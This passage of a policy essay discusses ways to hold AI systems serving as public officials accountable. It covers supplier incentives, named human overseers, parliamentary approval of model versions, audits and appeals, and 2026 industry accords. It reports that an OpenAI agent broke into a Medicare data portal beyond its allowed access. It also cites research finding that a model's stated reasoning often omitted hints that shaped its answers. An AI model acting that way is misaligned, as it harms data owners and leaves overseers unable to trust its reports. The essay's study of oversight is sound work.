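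The supplier could be that company. Suppose the agency pays it $10 million a year but holds back $4 million of that for three years, and deducts $4,000 for every refusal a tribunal overturns. In an ordinary year, if one victim in five appeals and wins, the supplier loses $400,000. After the faulty update, 4,000 successful appeals would lead to $16 million in deductions, but the supplier could lose no more than the agency was still holding.

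The supplier would then profit from having fewer successful appeals, which it could achieve by making better decisions, but also by making the appeal form confusing or the refusal letters vague. The agency would therefore have to keep control of the form and the letters. The system might also approve almost every doubtful claim, because people do not appeal against money they receive. If the agency penalised overpayments too, the supplier would face some of the pressure that led officials to build Robodebt.

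The strongest objection to paying an AI's supplier by results is that results are hard to measure, a problem Alesina and Tabellini also raise about paying human officials. The supplier's pay should probably depend only partly on results, with the rest of its incentive coming from its reputation and its chance of winning the next contract.

### Naming a human officer

The best-developed model for a person who takes the blame comes from British banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming that decisions were collective. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, was meant to end that excuse. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what she is responsible for. If the bank breaks the rules in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her, provided it proves she did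 not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove their innocence but dropped the idea before the regime started.

In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The case of Carlos Abarca, who ran information technology at TSB, is the most relevant to AI. When the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, many customers lost access to their money. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly, and in 2023 a regulator fined him £81,620.

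The regime is stronger than the arrangements that followed Robodebt in two ways. Regulators fined Abarca after he had left the bank, whereas Australia's Public Service Commission could not punish officials who had retired. Banks are also barred from paying these fines for their employees, while American governments cover almost all the damages police officers owe. But the fines are often small. TSB paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much as Abarca. Regulators had also imposed only a handful of fines on senior managers in the regime's first ten years.

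A statement of responsibilities might make one named officer answerable for testing an AI officeholder before deployment, monitoring its errors, checking the supplier's claims and suspending it when necessary. If she failed to take reasonable steps, a regulator could fine her. If she did everything properly and the system still harmed people, she would explain what happened but probably not be punished.

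The strongest objection is that an AI system's overseer would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions she did not control. The British model reduces this danger because it judges managers by what they did to prevent a failure. Abarca did not write the software, but he could have insisted on better evidence that it worked. The overseer would need similar powers, including a budget for testing and the right to suspend the system without the minister's permission.

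The same fairness limits how much blame she can take. After a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed, the public might want someone to resign, but she could truthfully say that she had done her job. She might also suspend the system too readily, because a regulator could punish her for leaving it running but would be unlikely to punish her for caution. Parliament could treat needless suspensions as failures too, but would then have to decide how many are too many.

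### Approving a particular version

A parliament could appoint an AI system more precisely than it can appoint a person. It could vote on one set of weights, identified by a digital fingerprint, together with the system's written instructions and objectives. Before the vote, members could read test results and see how the system decided past cases. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people are more likely to see power as rightful when the rules come from institutions they already recognise. He would have such institutions set important AI rules, with a stable public record of every change.

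The vote would mean little if the supplier could replace the system a week later. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes one technical test that counts an agent as new if it starts from default settings, carries over no stored information and has its own cryptographic keys. That test helps to stop a punished agent from returning under a different name. A parliament would worry about the opposite, that a supplier could pass off a very different system as an update.

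Suppliers would prefer to have it both ways. They would like an updated model to count as the same official when it needs approval, and as a different one when a committee asks about last year's mistakes. The law could prevent this by requiring approval for every significant change and keeping the supplier responsible for every version it had supplied. The size of the change could determine who approves it:

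| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| A security fix that changes no decisions in the tests | The agency, with an entry in a public record |
| New weights with the same objectives | A parliamentary committee, for a trial period |
| New objectives or a new supplier | The whole parliament |

To measure a change, the agency could run both versions on 10,000 past cases and count the decisions that differ. It should always compare the new version with the one that parliament approved, because small changes add up. If each monthly update changes up to 1 percent of decisions, as many as 12 percent could differ from the approved version's after a year. A change that affects few cases can also be serious. If 1 percent of the 10,000 decisions changed, all 100 could be on applications from recent immigrants.

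There is good reason to require approval when a supplier updates a model, because the update means a company changes how a public official makes decisions. Someone might object that this holds AI to a higher standard than judges and governors, who can change their minds in office, sometimes drastically, without another legislative vote. However, a governor who changes her mind has usually responded to evidence or argument, and she can explain the change.

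The more serious objection is that legislators may not understand what they are approving and could vote for whatever the supplier recommends. Legislators who do understand the AI's objectives could rewrite them to favour their own voters. Human appointments can go wrong in both ways, but legislators are more used to judging people than AI systems.

### Reasons, audits and appeals

An AI official might be more answerable than a human one. Abiri suggests that people receive a short letter in plain language when a decision has serious consequences. If nobody can explain each decision separately, the agency should publish principles describing what the system tries to do and will not do. People should then be able to have impartial reviewers with access to the records reconsider their case within a published time.

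Human agencies often fail to provide this because it takes too much time. At ten minutes each, letters for the benefits agency's 100,000 decisions would take almost 17,000 hours to write, or about a year's work for ten full-time employees. An AI system could write and translate all the letters at little cost.

A well-written explanation of a decision may still be misleading. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models hints that influenced their answers, then checked whether the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. People are also poor at explaining their own decisions, and the US Supreme Court held in 1941 that judges should not normally probe the thinking of officials who make administrative decisions.

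A reviewer can test the reason an AI system gives for a decision. If a refusal letter says the applicant earned too much, the reviewer can lower the income in the file and run the case again. If the system still refuses, the stated reason was not enough to explain the decision. Results may vary between runs, so the reviewer would have to repeat the test. Nobody can do anything similar with a human caseworker who has already seen the file.

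Auditors could use the same method to look for discrimination. Kun describes studies in which two people who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord to see whether he treats them differently. Matching people is slow and never perfect. With an AI system, an auditor could take 10,000 real applications, change only the applicant's nationality and count how many decisions change. The Dutch tax authority's model used citizenship as a factor, and a test like this would probably have exposed this long before the regulator did.

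Appeals could also help people who never appeal. When Australian tribunals rejected Robodebt's calculations, they mostly helped the person who had brought the case, and the scheme continued. Abiri wants remedies to fix the rules as well as the individual outcomes. An agency with a complete record of its AI system's decisions could search for every case with the same error and correct them together, and a law could require that search after every successful appeal.

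The law would also need to change. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that legal standards for giving reasons and for reviewing decisions in court still assume human officials. A court might lack the equipment or expertise to rerun a large model, and would then depend on experts, some of them working for the supplier. The advantages of rerunning a system are largest where many similar cases make patterns visible. A central bank makes only a few big decisions a year, and rerunning one would show how the system responded to the data but not whether the decision was right.

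### How AI companies answered in 2026

Nearly every proposal depends on a company that can explain its system and will report its failures. In 2026, governments had several chances to see how AI companies behave, though the cases involved security breaches, not official decisions.

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

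None of these layers gives an outside forum the power to impose consequences. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and might benefit from strict standards, but the gap she describes is real.

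The companies that signed the AI accord agreed on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. A future parliament could build on such audits if the law let it choose the auditor and see the full report.

Australia's experience with OpenAI shows why the power to demand information matters. In June 2026 one of the company's internal AI agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

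| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI therefore accounted for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office knew of the breach. The government took the other nine, and a minister answering for an AI official would depend on the same slow channels. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) suggests that the breach might have gone unnoticed without the company's email, in which case there would have been no hearing.

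On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to attend. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that the committee asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers directly. Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, which he accepted was a mistake. He said the company now monitors models in real time during training and had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

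The hearing fits most of Bovens's definition of accountability. A human representative explained what an AI system had done, answered questions and accepted criticism, and the company changed its procedures. He could offer an apology that people might take seriously, which suggests that a supplier's executive could take some of the blame for an AI official. But he had come voluntarily, and OpenAI had decided when to tell the government. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in parliament that reporting such incidents was at their discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

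Formal consequences are unlikely. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The prime minister called the breach minor.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government also plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose large penalties. Officials are considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. Under Australia's existing offence of failing to prevent foreign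 bribery, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

A rule requiring the company to prove that it had been careful would solve a problem that the Senior Managers Regime left open. For an AI officeholder, the rule could make the supplier keep the test results and records that a court would need. But a convicted company could not go to prison, and a fine might matter little to one of the richest companies in the world.

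Companies that report incidents on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. Too much protection could let a supplier report one serious failure after another without penalty, but with too little, a company may not report its next breach. The Robodebt investigators faced a similar trade-off between getting answers and punishing people.
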